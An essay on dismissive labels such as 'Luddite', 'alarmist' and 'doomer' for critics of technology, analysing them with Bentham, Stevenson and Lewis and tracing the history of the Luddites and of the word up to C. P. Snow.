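# Luddite, alarmist, doomer: dismissive labels for critics of technology

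## How a dismissive label works in an argument

A dismissive label is a name for a person or group that describes their view and implies that nobody need take it seriously. Disputes over technology have produced many. "Luddite" comes from an English textile workers' movement of 1811 to 1817, some of whose members broke machines. "Alarmist" and "prophet of doom" were common in the disputes over pesticides and economic growth that began in the 1960s. The argument over artificial intelligence in the 2020s added "doomer" and "decel". "Doomer" is a usually pejorative name for someone who thinks AI may cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. "Decel", short for "decelerationist", is a derogatory name for someone who wants to slow technological progress. Critics of technology also have dismissive names for their opponents, and sometimes for each other.

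These labels can fairly sum up a person's position or take the place of an argument against it. It is usually hard to tell which from the word alone, because much depends on what the speaker has already shown. Philosophers and essayists have written about this problem since at least the 1820s, and a single remark can illustrate most of what they found.

### One sentence, taken apart

Suppose a hospital is about to install a machine that reads prescriptions and dispenses drugs. A pharmacist who watched the trial tells the board that the machine confused two similarly named drugs in 6 of 2,000 prescriptions, and asks for a delay. A board member replies, "That is just what a Luddite would say."

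"Luddite" partly describes the pharmacist as someone who objects to machines in general. Her objection to this machine fits that description, and her colleagues could check whether it is true by recalling what she said about the last one. The word is also a judgement, since the board member does not mean it as a compliment. The reply does not mention the 6 prescriptions, and the board learns nothing from it about how often the machine confuses drugs, how much harm a wrong drug would do, or what a delay would cost.

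The remark "just what a Luddite would say" contains a sound inference. If someone would give the same warning whether or not the machine was safe, the board learns nothing about the machine's safety from the fact that she gave it. That is a reason to discount her word, but not the trial log, which would show the same 6 errors if the machine's manufacturer read it out.

A remark like this can have four effects. First, it divides people into camps. A board that held a dozen opinions about dates, wards and suppliers is now split into those for the machine and those against it, and the member who wanted it in only two wards must pick a side. Second, it puts other critics on the defensive, so that a nurse with a similar worry begins "I'm no Luddite, but" and spends her first minute trying to sound respectable. Third, it explains a belief by the believer's character, as when the board concludes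 that the pharmacist worries because she is a worrier. Fourth, it takes the place of a reply if the chair thanks both speakers and calls the vote as though someone had answered the objection.

### Names that assume the verdict

To beg the question is to assume the point in dispute. The stock example is the explanation that opium causes sleep because it is soporific. In *The Book of Fallacies* (1824), the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham credited Aristotle with listing the fallacy but complained that Aristotle had missed the most effective way to commit it, which is with a single word.

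Bentham divided moral vocabulary into neutral words, such as "desire", "labour" and "character"; eulogistic words, which carry approval, such as "industry", "honour" and "generosity"; and dyslogistic words, which carry disapproval, such as "lust", "avarice" and "prodigality". A speaker who uses a dyslogistic name openly asserts that a person did or wanted something, and also implies that the person deserves general disapproval. The implied claim is usually the one that needs proof, but the audience tends to accept it without noticing. Logicians now call such a name a question-begging epithet. "Alarmist" is one if it is applied to the pharmacist's warning before anyone has opened the trial log, because the word means that the alarm is exaggerated, which has not yet been shown.

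Bentham described how a politician might try to stop an improvement. Attacking it under that name would sound absurd, so he should choose a broader word that undeniably covers it and already has a bad reputation. In Bentham's day "innovation" was such a word. It meant something new and bad, and since every improvement is new, nobody could quickly show that the word didn't apply.

Reformers were once the ones insulted, as innovators, and opposing them was respectable. Peter Singer (2015), the moral philosopher, gives the abolition of "rotten boroughs" as an example of the reforms Bentham had in mind. These were parliamentary seats with so few electors that a landowner could in effect choose the member, while Manchester had no member at all. Opponents met such proposals with the cry "No innovation!" Bentham called this the hobgoblin argument, after the servant who frightens a child with "Here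 it comes!" without saying what is coming. He answered that the objection would apply to everything, because every old institution, including the House of Commons, was once new.

Bentham treated the cry more fairly than this summary suggests. He conceded that every change does some harm. Somebody has to draft the new law, and people lose income, rank or expectations that they had under the old one. An opponent who names such a loss has made what Bentham called a "relevant and specific argument", and may be owed compensation. He commits the fallacy when inquiry does not bear out the alleged loss and he falls back on the watchword. If he says that he objects only to violent and dangerous changes, Bentham asks him to distinguish those from the rest, and points out that he gives up the watchword as soon as he starts to do so.

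The people who cried "No innovation!" were warning of danger, and Bentham, after refuting them, gave them names of his own. He called the horror of innovation a disease, and imagined a lawyer, a holder of a paid post without duties, a contractor, a country gentleman and a priest each confessing the private interest behind their alarm. This way of diagnosing people who warn against progress would fit an argument about technology two centuries later.

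### How a word comes to cover so many people

Few people called Luddites have broken a machine, but the word still works as an insult. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson described this kind of shift in 1938. In what he called persuasive definition, a speaker gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning and leaves its emotional charge more or less unchanged. ICAR's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition* retells his example, in which two people discuss a friend. One points to the friend's thin education, clumsy conversation and lack of literary references, and concludes that he has no culture. The other says he has deeper culture than most because he is imaginative, sensitive and original. The second speaker has changed what "culture" describes but kept the word's prestige, which now applies to the friend.

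A speaker can widen the definition of an insult while keeping its full stigma. *Is Every Definition Persuasive?* (Pruś and Aberdein, 2022) gives the example of someone who defines racism as any unequal treatment on the basis of ethnicity, then calls a voter racist for supporting an electoral law that favours ethnic minorities. Similarly, if a speaker stretches "Luddite" from smashing a loom to asking for another month of trials, the contempt carries over. Stevenson also described the reverse, which he called a quasi-definition. The description stays the same but the tone changes, as when someone presents cowardice as the reasonable protection of oneself and one's family. People who adopt an insult as a proud name for themselves are attempting something similar.

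Logicians disagree about how much of this is cheating. Pruś and Aberdein quote Richard Robinson's 1950 verdict that a persuasive definition is "at best a mistake and at worst a lie". They contrast it with the view of Douglas Walton, a Canadian theorist of argument, that such a definition is itself an argument, open to reasons for and against. Walton and Fabrizio Macagno divided the argument into steps. One step classifies the thing, and another draws on the value that people attach to the class. At the hospital, the argument would be that the pharmacist opposes installing this machine now, that whoever opposes installing a machine is a Luddite, and that the opinions of Luddites about machines count for nothing. She can object at several points. She can accept that she opposes the machine but deny that this makes her a Luddite, or she can leave the label unchallenged and ask why it should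 count against a trial log.

People who use a dismissive label usually leave the argument behind it unstated. In *The Acts of Defining*, Macagno and Walton (2014) observe that emotive words can hide the facts, or hide that a definition is in dispute, and that either way the hearer loses the chance to judge. In *The Argumentative Uses of Emotive Language*, they also discuss the burden of proof. In the hospital case, that burden falls on the pharmacist, even though the board member made the accusation. Answering a label can also take much more work than applying one. Bentham mentions that the single word "faction", applied to the Whig party, provoked Lord Erskine into publishing a whole defence of the party.

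Andrew Aberdein (1997) makes a similar complaint in *Persuasive Definition*, that a persuasive definition is much easier to make than to rebut. He also warns that if there is no good defence against the charge of persuasive definition, people can use the charge to discredit reasonable arguments. He therefore judges a redefinition by what the speaker discloses. It is legitimate when the speaker makes plain that it belongs to a particular theory, and can say why the disputed word, rather than a new one, should carry the new sense. For example, Gandhi reportedly defined victory as an outcome in which the defeated do not hate the victor. That changes the meaning of "victory" a good deal, but it deceives nobody, and the listener can see what sort of case Gandhi would make for it.

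The essayist Scott Alexander described a related idea, the noncentral fallacy, in 2012. *The Central Fallacy*, a later companion essay, restates it as using the features of a category's typical members against a member that lacks them. Martin Luther King was a criminal in the sense that he knowingly broke a law against peaceful protest. But people dislike criminals because the typical criminal is greedy and preys on the innocent, and that reason doesn't apply to King. Bentham described the same trick from the speaker's side when he advised finding a broader word with a bad name.

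Alexander adds that the trick works partly because the natural response is to deny the label. Someone who insists that King was no criminal is now arguing about whether King broke a law, which he did. The nurse who opens with "I'm no Luddite" makes the same mistake, because she has agreed to talk about what she is and has half admitted that her worry could be ignored if she were a Luddite. Bentham saw some reformers do this when they answered the cry of "innovation" with the slogan that time itself is the greatest innovator, implying that their measure was no real change. He compared them to an attorney whose client was being sued on a forged bond, and who advised the client to forge a release. The reformers ignored the merits of the measure, just as their opponents did, and conceded that a real change would have been objectionable.

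### Explaining the believer

Someone might also tell the pharmacist that she is afraid for her job. This is an ad hominem, an argument about the person making a claim instead of the claim itself. An ad hominem made before she speaks ("our next speaker has never liked a machine in her life") is called poisoning the well. It discredits a speaker in advance so that the audience discounts whatever she says.

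Bentham listed several kinds of personal attack, including attacks on a proposer's designs, character, motives, consistency, associates and even namesakes. His main objection to them was practical. A good measure is good whatever its author hoped to gain from it, and a voter who opposes everything a bad man supports lets that man control his vote: "You split upon the rocks, because he has avoided them". Bentham thought personal attacks were so common because they require none of the labour or knowledge of the subject that relevant arguments do, and are more exciting to listen to.

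He allowed an attack on character in one case: when a speaker offers nothing except authority, the attack answers the appeal in kind. If the pharmacist had said only "trust me, I have done this for thirty years", the board could properly have considered her record of predictions about earlier machines.

In the 1940s, the literary scholar and novelist C. S. Lewis named the most elaborate form of this habit "Bulverism". In a passage reprinted by Futility Closet (2023), he complains of a modern method that assumes without discussion that a man is wrong and then explains at length how he became so silly. Lewis invented a founder for the method, Ezekiel Bulver. In the story, as retold in A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), the young Ezekiel overhears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers, "Oh, you say that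 because you are a man." The boy concludes that "refutation is no necessary part of argument". But the father's claim is a theorem, so it would be true even if his wife were right about why he said it.

Lewis still allows psychological explanations of an error, but only after the argument has been refuted: "show that a man is wrong before you start explaining why". Bentham more or less follows this rule, since he spends several pages on what is wrong with the cry of "No innovation!" before presenting the confessions of his lawyer and his priest. Someone breaks it by answering a forecast of AI catastrophe with the remark that pessimists enjoy feeling important, or a forecast of abundance with the remark that optimists own shares. Both remarks may be accurate, but they don't change how likely the forecasts are.

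### What can be said for labels

People need short names, because nobody will keep repeating "those who think that AI may cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe" in a conversation. Any short name that catches on will pick up a tone from the people who use it. Aberdein sees nothing wrong with choosing words that favour one's own cause, within limits. "Pro-choice" and "pro-life" both stretch the meaning of the words they contain, but neither is likely to mislead anyone about what its supporters want, and he accuses the two lobbies of nothing worse than efficient public relations.

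The names of fallacies are also labels, and people can misuse them in the way those names describe. Alexander, then writing as Yvain, had called the noncentral fallacy "the worst argument in the world". One commenter liked his essay but objected that such a title gets in the way of a neutral discussion of how bad the fallacy is. Another had registered the phrase as an internet address so that opponents would believe it was a "real thing", and a third joked that logical fallacies are bad and this was a logical fallacy. *Defending the Non Central Fallacy*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that showing an argument fits a fallacy's pattern does not refute it. The critic has to lay the argument out in that pattern and show that it no longer convinces, and sometimes it still does.

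The best defence of labels is that they can convey evidence. "We have heard this before" is a poor refutation, but it may be true, and it draws attention to a reference class, the set of past cases to which a new case is compared. Bentham considered a crude version of this argument, made by opponents of relief for Catholics in his time, who said that earlier Catholics had burned heretics, so living ones would too if they had the power. He allowed that the comparison has some weight so far as the two groups share an interest. But a shared name is only a sign of a shared interest, and sometimes a misleading one, as Bentham illustrated by asking whether the Romans of his own day aspired to recover the empire of the world. Past cases are informative to the extent that the new case resembles them in whatever caused their outcomes.

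A good reference class could supply a starting probability, which specific evidence can then raise or lower. Suppose that 5% of similar past alarms came true, so that of 1,000 alarms, 50 were true and 950 were false. Suppose also that evidence as specific as the pharmacist's log is ten times as likely to turn up when an alarm is true, say with 80% of true alarms and 8% of false ones. Then 40 true alarms and 76 false ones have such evidence, so an alarm with it has about a 34% chance of being true (40 out of 116).

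The label conveys at most the 5% base rate. The factor of ten comes from the log, so a board member who considers only the label arrives at a probability about seven times too low. The result depends on both numbers. If 1% of similar alarms came true, the same evidence would raise the probability only to about 9%, and if 20% did, to about 71%. If the evidence were as likely under a false alarm as under a true one, the probability would stay at 5%, and the board member would be right to dismiss the warning. When a warning rests only on someone's word, that person's record also affects the strength of the evidence, but in that case the board should ask for the record.

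Even the 5% figure needs defending. The pharmacist's warning is both a complaint about a new machine and a complaint by a pharmacist with trial data. The second class is much smaller, and its complaints may turn out to be right at a very different rate. Successful precautions also make the count less reliable, because an alarm that people heeded in time can look false years later.

A low probability does not settle what to do either. Suppose a serious mix-up would do harm that the hospital values at £10 million, and a delay costing £200,000 would prevent it. At a 5% probability the expected loss is £500,000, so the board should delay even on the figure most favourable to the person who said "Luddite". If the delay cost £1 million, a 34% probability would justify it but 5% would not. Bentham made the general point against politicians who dismissed a proposed remedy because nobody had complained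 yet. He wrote that their rule would have us build no parapets on a bridge until accidents had caused an outcry. But delays also harm people, and a board that stopped for every one-in-a-billion warning would never open a ward, so someone who warns of a harm must still produce evidence, however large the imagined harm is.

### Replacing the label

A reader can test a dismissive label by replacing it with a checkable claim that the speaker is prepared to defend, then seeing whether the conclusion still follows.

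The board member could replace "Luddite" with several claims. "She has opposed every machine we bought in the last ten years, and all of them worked" can be checked. If true, it is a reason to discount her word, but hardly a reason to discount the log. "Our staff make the same mistake more often than 6 times in 2,000" can also be checked, and it is a better reply than the label because it answers her without insulting her. "People like her always say that" can't be checked because it names no people or occasions. If the board member can offer nothing else, the word "Luddite" added only tone to the argument.

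Stevenson argued in *Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937) that a clearer substitute for an unclear word need not feel identical to it, but must let people say everything they still want to say. Someone who replaces "doomer" with "she puts the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%" and still misses the old word probably misses the contempt. The woman herself might accept the longer description, and it leaves open whether her figure is right.

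Some labels pass this test. "Alarmist" is a fair description of a forecaster who predicted a disaster in a specific year three times and was wrong each time, provided that the person using the word can cite the three forecasts. Passing shows only that the label makes a claim that can be examined, and that claim may still be false or irrelevant. The test also applies to the labels that critics of technology use. Someone who calls an optimist a "shill" should be able to name the company and the payment, and even then the optimist's argument still needs an answer.

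## 1811 to 1817: what the Luddites wanted and how they were described

The Luddites chose their own name and signed it to letters in which they told an employer which machine or practice they objected to and what they would do if he kept it. These complaints were specific enough to answer, and a few people did. Many officials and early historians instead described the Luddites themselves, as an ignorant mob or a secret army.

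### Three trades and their machines

The machine-breaking began during an economic slump. Britain was at war with Napoleon, and its blockade of French-controlled ports, under decrees called the Orders in Council, had led the United States to close its own ports to British ships. Randall (2006), in *'Engines of Mischief'*, adds that the harvests of 1810 and 1811 were both poor, so food prices rose while textile workers were losing orders. Workers in three regions then attacked machines, though their targets and, to some extent, their reasons differed.

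In Nottinghamshire and the neighbouring counties, the dispute was about stockings. Knitters there worked at stocking frames, a type of hand-operated machine already some two centuries old. Most rented their frames from hosiers, the merchants who gave out the work and paid for it by the piece. A good stocking was "full-fashioned", meaning the knitter made it in one piece. On a wider frame, a less skilled worker could knit a flat sheet of cloth, which someone else cut up and sewed into cheap stockings. Knitters had long used wide frames to make pantaloons without objection. They objected to using them for stockings because these "cut-ups" looked like full-fashioned stockings, damaged the trade's reputation and lowered the price of properly made work.

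Binfield (2004) explains in *Luddites and Luddism* that they also objected to "colts", workers who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required. In March 1812 the hosier George Rowbottom received a letter from "Genaral Lud", with a drawing of a gallows, warning him that no man in four nearby places would take out work unless it was "full price full fashion and proper price and size".

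The knitters believed the law was on their side. Charles II had granted their company a charter in 1663, and by Randall's account it allowed the destruction of frames that made "spurious articles". The charter still had some legal force in 1808, when, Binfield notes, the company won a case against a man who had set up shop without being a freeman of the trade.

In the West Riding of Yorkshire, the most active Luddites were croppers, who finished woollen cloth by cutting its raised surface smooth with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds. The gig mill raised the surface by machine, and the shearing frame cut it. A Tudor statute had banned gig mills, but Parliament repealed it in 1809. A Mr Smith, who owned shearing frames, received a letter telling him to pull down "those detestable Shearing Frames" by the end of the next week. The writer threatened that otherwise at least 300 men would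 come to destroy the frames and burn his buildings.

Around Manchester, the attackers' target was the steam-powered loom, which employers used to cut the wages of skilled cotton weavers. These looms stood in large factories, so attackers came in crowds, often on the same days as food riots. Letters from this region more often asked for a minimum wage and an end to child labour. Letter writers gave Thomas Garside, a Stockport manufacturer, seven days to remove his dressing machines, which strengthened thread for the power looms. They said they had meant to burn his factory but had held back for the sake of other masters who occupied parts of it.

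### Raids, killings and the gallows

The first raiders in the Midlands disabled frames that were making cut-ups by pulling out the jack-wires, which did little damage. On 11 March 1811 a crowd at Arnold, near Nottingham, smashed fifty frames. A year later a Yorkshire servant, John Sykes, described a raid at Linthwaite in a sworn statement reproduced in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* He said thirty or more men with blackened or disguised faces came to the door between one and two in the morning. They put the household under guard, broke ten pairs of shears and a brushing machine, and threatened to blow up the premises if they ever found machinery there again.

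In April 1812 about 150 men attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, near Huddersfield, and the defenders shot two of them dead. On 28 April George Mellor and other Luddites ambushed and killed another mill owner, William Horsfall. According to Smithsonian magazine's *What the Luddites Really Fought Against*, Horsfall had supposedly boasted that he would ride up to his britches in Luddite blood. The article also reports that at a mill near Manchester that month, the owner's men fired into a crowd of some 2,000 and killed at least three people, and soldiers killed at least five more the next day.

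The government sent about 12,000 troops against the Luddites. Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, points out that this was a much larger army than the one Wellington took to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. Breaking a stocking frame had carried a penalty of up to fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony. The UK Parliament's *Frame Breaking Act* of 20 March 1812 raised the penalty to death, and applied it also to anyone who forced a way into a house intending to break a frame or cut the lace on it. The Act required anyone in charge of another person's frame to tell the owner within 24 hours if somebody broke it. Judges seem to have passed no death sentences under the Act, because they could already impose them under older laws.

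They used those laws at York in January 1813, when a special court tried the Yorkshire cases. The Crown charged more than 60 men, some of whom had no connection with the movement. The court acquitted 30, and the prosecution dropped many cases for lack of evidence. The authorities transported some of the men and hanged 17, including Mellor and two others for Horsfall's murder.

### The answers they received

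The poet Lord Byron used his first speech in the House of Lords, on 27 February 1812, to oppose the frame-breaking bill. Two days earlier, in a letter quoted in King's Collections' *Introduction to Britannia*, he had told Lord Holland, an ally on the question, that he feared Holland would think him "half a frame-breaker myself". Like the nurse at the hospital who said "I'm no Luddite, but", Byron was trying not to be taken for a machine-breaker, though "Luddite" had not yet become an insult.

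According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Byron's speech addressed the causes of the unrest. He had just come from Nottinghamshire, where he had seen men who could not feed their children. He said the new frames let one man do the work of many, and that the work was so poor the trade called it "Spider work". He granted that in good times such machines might have enriched the master without hurting the worker, but said that with goods rotting unsold in warehouses, they made the distress worse. He asked for an inquiry before Parliament voted for more hangings.

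Byron also objected to the words used to describe the Luddites. "You call these men a mob, desperate, dangerous, and ignorant," he told the Lords, and reminded them that this mob worked their fields and manned their navy. He kept the word "mob" but changed its tone, saying that "a mob too often speaks the sentiments of the people". This was close to what Stevenson would later call a quasi-definition.

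The Lord Chancellor replied that the rioters had a "mistaken notion" of their own interests, since all these improvements worked to their advantage. The Earl of Lauderdale agreed, arguing that demand for labour always rose soon after an improvement in machinery. This was a substantive reply that could have been checked. Lauderdale still wanted an inquiry, because he blamed much of the distress on government policy. The Earl of Harrowby said that an inquiry "could answer no useful purpose", and the House voted 32 to 17 against adjourning the debate.

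A better answer, which gave reasons as well as insults, appeared the next month on a Manchester handbill addressed to "Fellow Weavers!" and signed "An Old Weaver". Going trade by trade, the writer said that colliers sold coal for the steam engines, and that spinners and weavers had four times as many jobs as before machinery. They could also rear a family easily, the writer said, because their "little children" could now earn a living. The writer compared the rioters to ferrymen who had rioted against a new bridge over the Thames, although it saved thousands of travellers time and money, and called the ferrymen impudent and the rioters unreasonable.

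The handbill also admitted that some people would lose, and asked what right a few had to complain when everyone else gained. By Bentham's standard, their complaint was relevant if they could name their loss, and the croppers could. A rise in total employment did little for them, because the cloth trade could double in size without employing men to cut with hand shears. By the middle of the century, the woollen industry had largely given up hand production. The claim about jobs also did not answer the knitters' complaint about shoddy stockings, and the handbill's praise of children's earnings would hardly have pleased people who were protesting about cheap, untrained labour.

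### How Ned Ludd became a half-wit

The earliest known account of Ned Ludd's origins appeared in the *Nottingham Review* on 20 December 1811, and Luddite Bicentenary's *20th December 1811* (2011) transcribes it. In this account, Ned was an apprentice knitter at Anstey, near Leicester, who disliked being confined at the frame. His master complained to a magistrate, who recommended "a little whipping". Ned then demolished the machine with a great hammer. According to the newspaper, the frame-breakers had "thought proper to assume his name, and conceal their own". In another version, his master told him to "square his needles", meaning to adjust the frame, but Ned took the order literally and flattened them.

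Ned probably never existed, but protesters used his name. Three days after that article, someone issued the notice transcribed in The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*, which threatened informers with death "by order of King Lud". Randall finds him a surprising choice because he was hardly a hero, and takes the choice as a sign that the knitters could laugh at themselves. In their song "General Ludd's Triumph", he outdoes Robin Hood, and his anger is "entirely confined to wide frames" and to people who cut the old prices. The name soon spread well beyond the stocking trade. In May 1812 a Gloucestershire clothier received a threatening letter signed "E. LUD". A 15-year-old employee turned out to have written it, and the judge blamed the newspapers.

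In the 1811 story, Ned is an apprentice who has a motive because somebody had him whipped. Later reference books left this out. Webster's Revised Unabridged Dictionary's *Luddite* (1913) derives the name from "a half-witted man" and defines the Luddites as "riotous persons" who tried to prevent the use of labour-saving machinery. Donnelly (1986), in *Luddites Past and Present*, gives the half-witted boy as the traditional account and cites many dictionaries and encyclopaedias for the word's history. Without the whipping, the movement sounds as though it had no grievance, and a reader who looks up the word can come away thinking the Luddites were half-witted before learning what they asked for.

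David Linton's 1992 article in *Labor History* is titled "The Luddites: How Did They Get That Bad Reputation?" The officials who hunted the Luddites must be part of the answer. Navickas (2005), in *The search for 'General Ludd'*, describes magistrates who sent spies to find a commander who did not exist. One militiaman reported seeing Ludd with a pike in his hand and an unnaturally white face. At a trial over illegal oaths, one of the prosecution's witnesses, most of whom were local militiamen or a magistrate's spies, had heard that General Ludd was reviewing about 300 men two or three times a week. General Maitland, whom the Home Office sent north to restore order, reported in May 1812 that a conspiracy existed, but on a smaller scale than many people believed.

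This picture of a drilled army was hard to reconcile with the Lord Chancellor's description, in the Lords, of people too confused to know their own interests. Magistrates feared that the same people could organise a revolution across several counties. Both descriptions could be used to justify refusing to bargain with them.

Not all newspapers took the official side. In November 1811 the *Nottingham Journal* reported that the attackers were destroying frames of "a new construction". Within three weeks the *Nottingham Review* said that people were breaking frames because the goods made on them were worthless and "deceptive to the eye", not because the frames were new.

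Victorian writers disagreed too. Samuel Smiles, who wrote *Self-Help*, said that machines had greatly increased the number of lace-makers, but that workers began to whisper that the machines were taking their places and formed an "extensive conspiracy" to destroy them (reprinted on the Victorian Web). The best-known attack on lace machines came at Loughborough on 28 June 1816, when sixteen men broke into John Heathcoat's factory and destroyed more than fifty frames. Navickas records in *Loughborough Luddism and the Pentrich Rising* that the firm had just cut wages by a third.

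William Felkin's history of the hosiery trade, published in 1867, was closer to the knitters' own account. In the extract in History of Information's *William Felkin Reports that Luddism Began with the Destruction of Stocking Frames*, Felkin calls frame-breaking a "mode of intimidating employers into compliance". But Smiles's version suited the Victorians better, and Randall traces the later insult, which implies blind hostility to technology, to their pride in industry. The best-known picture of Luddites at work is also misleading. Hargreaves (2012), in *Yorkshire Luddism*, shows that it cannot date from the Luddites' time, because the machine they are smashing is a Jacquard loom, which British weavers did not yet use.

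### Bargaining or insurrection

Eric Hobsbawm argued in 1952 that the Luddites broke machines to put pressure on employers, a tactic he called "collective bargaining by riot". A book published two years earlier had called Luddism a "pointless, frenzied, industrial Jacquerie", after a French peasant revolt. Knitters worked in ones and twos in cottages spread over many villages, with no strike fund and no legal union, so it was hard to stop them all working at once. But nobody could work a broken frame, and the hosier who owned it bore the loss. As evidence, Hobsbawm cited an 1814 letter from the town clerk of Nottingham, who wrote that knitters who owned their frames could simply strike, but that breaking frames was perhaps the most effective weapon against hosiers who rented them out.

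The events of March 1811 fit this account well. Fifteen days after the attack at Arnold, the hosiers held a public meeting, condemned the frame-breaking, and recommended paying "the OLD PRICES" for full-fashioned work. The agreement seems to have lasted through the summer, and the attacks began again when it broke down in the autumn.

E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), called Luddism a "quasi-insurrectionary" movement with political aims. A leaflet that circulated in Yorkshire early in 1812 gives his view some support. It called on croppers, weavers and the public to take up arms, and declared that "all Nobles and Tyrants must be brought down". Malcolm Thomis, in *The Luddites* (1970), thought the movement was limited and unpolitical. He also argued that attacking machines did not imply hostility to machinery as such, since a machine was merely an exposed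 target.

The movement's small size is evidence against Thompson's account. Richard Jones found that it never had more than a couple of thousand members, in a textile industry that employed a million people, the University of Cambridge (2012) reported. Groups of four to ten did most of the machine-breaking. Jones describes the Luddites as elite craftsmen with local grievances, and thinks unskilled workers, who had been losing jobs to machines for years, had little reason to join them.

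The movement's secrecy makes its support hard to measure. Hobsbawm notes that nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a Luddite, and takes this as a sign of overwhelming sympathy. But King Lud had threatened to kill informers, so some people probably kept silent out of fear.

The regions may also have differed in their politics. Binfield tentatively suggests that the knitters' charter kept them moderate, because they could demand that the country respect an existing law. The croppers had only their old statute against gig mills, and by 1812 they had lost it. Thompson's reading fits Yorkshire better than Nottingham, while Thomis's fits Nottingham better.

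### Whether they wanted the machines gone

Kevin Binfield, who edited the Luddites' writings, told Smithsonian magazine that the Luddites "were totally fine with machines". He said they wanted good products made by workers who had served an apprenticeship and earned decent wages, and that "those were their only concerns".

This is mostly right about the Midlands. A Nottingham magistrate, Robert Baker, wrote in February 1812 that resentment against hosiers who paid less than the usual price had been "the leading feature" of the attacks. The raiders seldom stole, and after one raid they sent back some cloth that a man had carried off. But Baker also reported that they broke wide frames because they were wide, and that he could find no motive for some of the attacks. In January 1812 masked men at Lenton destroyed five frames that were all, according to the reward poster, working at full price.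 The workmen certified this themselves and may have wanted to please their master, but if they were telling the truth, the raid was not a punishment for low pay.

The northern letters are harder to reconcile with Binfield's remark. The writer to Mr Smith did not offer to spare his shearing frames if he raised wages. The people who threatened Garside said they were "fully Determin'd to Destroy both Dressing Machines and Steam looms", whoever owned them. Hobsbawm thought most resistance to new machines was surprisingly weak, but he made an exception for the croppers. Knitters would leave a wide frame alone if the hosier went back to using it for pantaloons, but a shearing frame had no such harmless use, because its only purpose was to do a cropper's job with less skill.

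Binfield also argues that machines were not the main cause of Luddism, since it ended while the machines remained. The government withdrew the Orders in Council, food became somewhat cheaper, and some employers made concessions on wages and on how they used their machines. But the government had also used spies, soldiers and executions against the Luddites, and these could have ended the movement even if machines had been its only grievance.

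It is therefore fair to say that some Luddites wanted particular machines abolished, but much harder to argue that they opposed machinery in general, because the knitters who started the movement worked at machines for a living.

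## 1947 to 1986: Luddite becomes an insult for critics of any technology

For more than a century after 1817, people seldom used the word "Luddite", and nearly always for the English machine-breakers. Between the late 1940s and the mid-1980s, it became a common insult for anyone with doubts about a technology. By the end of that period, people had been called Luddites for challenging genetic engineering in court and for striking to keep coal mines open. Economists also used the word to name an argument, the "Luddite fallacy", which is the only use of the word that involves a claim precise enough to test.

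### From a historical name to a general one

Wordorigins.org's *Luddite* (2025) quotes a report from near Nottingham in the *Times* of London of 30 January 1812 that "the Luddites are engaged in their mischievous work". The earliest example it quotes of the word's wider use, beyond the original Luddites, is from a George Sokolsky column in the *Houston Chronicle* of 15 February 1947. The column opposed David Lilienthal, President Truman's choice to run the new Atomic Energy Commission. "I'm not suggesting that we assume a Luddite attitude toward atomic energy," Sokolsky wrote, before asking for more regard for social consequences "than a Marxist is willing to assume".

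Sokolsky was denying that the word applied to him, much like the nurse who began "I'm no Luddite, but". He would hardly have done so unless he expected readers to think badly of such an attitude, so other people had probably used the word as an insult before him. He then used another label, "Marxist", against the other side.

That October the *Washington Post* compared the Luddites with James Caesar Petrillo, the head of the American musicians' union, who was fighting phonographs and juke boxes. The *Post* said that machines had thrown the original Luddites out of work and into destitution, while few of Petrillo's members were in danger of starving. It meant to embarrass Petrillo, but it stated a difference he could have disputed and presented the Luddites as having the better excuse.

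Other accounts put the change later. According to the BBC's *Are you a Luddite?*, the *Oxford English Dictionary* gives 1970 as the first use for people who refuse technology, in the magazine *New Scientist*. Edler's encyclopaedia entry *Luddites and Luddism* says that the word had largely disappeared by the mid-1800s and that the novelist C. P. Snow revived it in 1959. These dates conflict less than they seem to, because a dictionary's first quotation is only the earliest one its editors had found. Sokolsky's column, 23 years older than the *New Scientist* quotation, shows that Snow did not invent the wider sense, though his lecture reached far more people than a column in Houston and may have done more to spread it.

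The meaning seems to have widened in stages. In 1952 Hobsbawm noted that most non-specialists treated "Luddite" and "machine-wrecker" as interchangeable. They applied the word to other periods, but still only to people who broke machines. Many American readers may not have known the word at all, since *Time* magazine defined it for them as late as 1975.

Google Ngram, which counts words in scanned books by year of publication, shows a 300-fold rise in "Luddite" between 1960 and 2000, according to Wordorigins.org. The site warns that errors in dating and text recognition make the exact figure unreliable, but considers so marked a trend probably real. The word was also so rare in 1960 that a small error in the starting figure would change the multiple a great deal. The count includes references to the historical Luddites as well as uses of the insult, and historians published major books on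 the Luddites in these decades. Wordorigins.org attributes the rise to computers and the word's broader meaning, which is plausible, but a word count can't show why people chose the word.

### Snow's "natural Luddites"

Snow, a novelist who had trained as a scientist, complained that his scientific and literary friends had almost stopped talking to each other. In his Cambridge lecture *The Two Cultures*, Snow (1959) said that intellectuals outside science had "never tried, wanted, or been able to understand the industrial revolution" and concluded that "Intellectuals, in particular literary intellectuals, are natural Luddites."

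Snow named Ruskin, William Morris, Thoreau, Emerson and Lawrence, none of whom had broken a machine, and dismissed their various responses to industry as not much more than "screams of horror". By distinguishing "practical Luddites and intellectual ones", he extended the word to cover feelings about machines as well as attacks on them. He also applied it to people of a higher social class than the knitters of 1811, who were going hungry. His intellectuals belonged to a culture that, as he pointed out, had done very well out of industrial wealth.

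Snow gave an argument along with the insult, unlike many who used it later. He said industrialisation was "the only hope of the poor", because nothing else had brought food, health and education to ordinary people. His evidence was that in any country where the poor had the chance, they had left the land for the factories as fast as the factories could take them. He could respect someone who gave up industrial comforts and accepted the early deaths that would result, but not someone who imposed that choice on others. He admitted that industrialisation also brought losses, including that an industrial society is easy to organise for all-out war.

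This is a strong reply to anyone who wishes industry had never existed, but it does not address objections to a particular factory or to how its owner divides the gains, and most of the Luddites' complaints were of that kind. Snow's evidence about the intellectuals was also weaker than his evidence about the poor. He once asked guests at a literary party what a machine tool was, and they "looked shifty", but people can be ignorant of machine tools without being hostile to them. He knew his division into two cultures was crude and warned that "the number 2 is a very dangerous number", but he kept it because he thought further refinement would do more harm than good.

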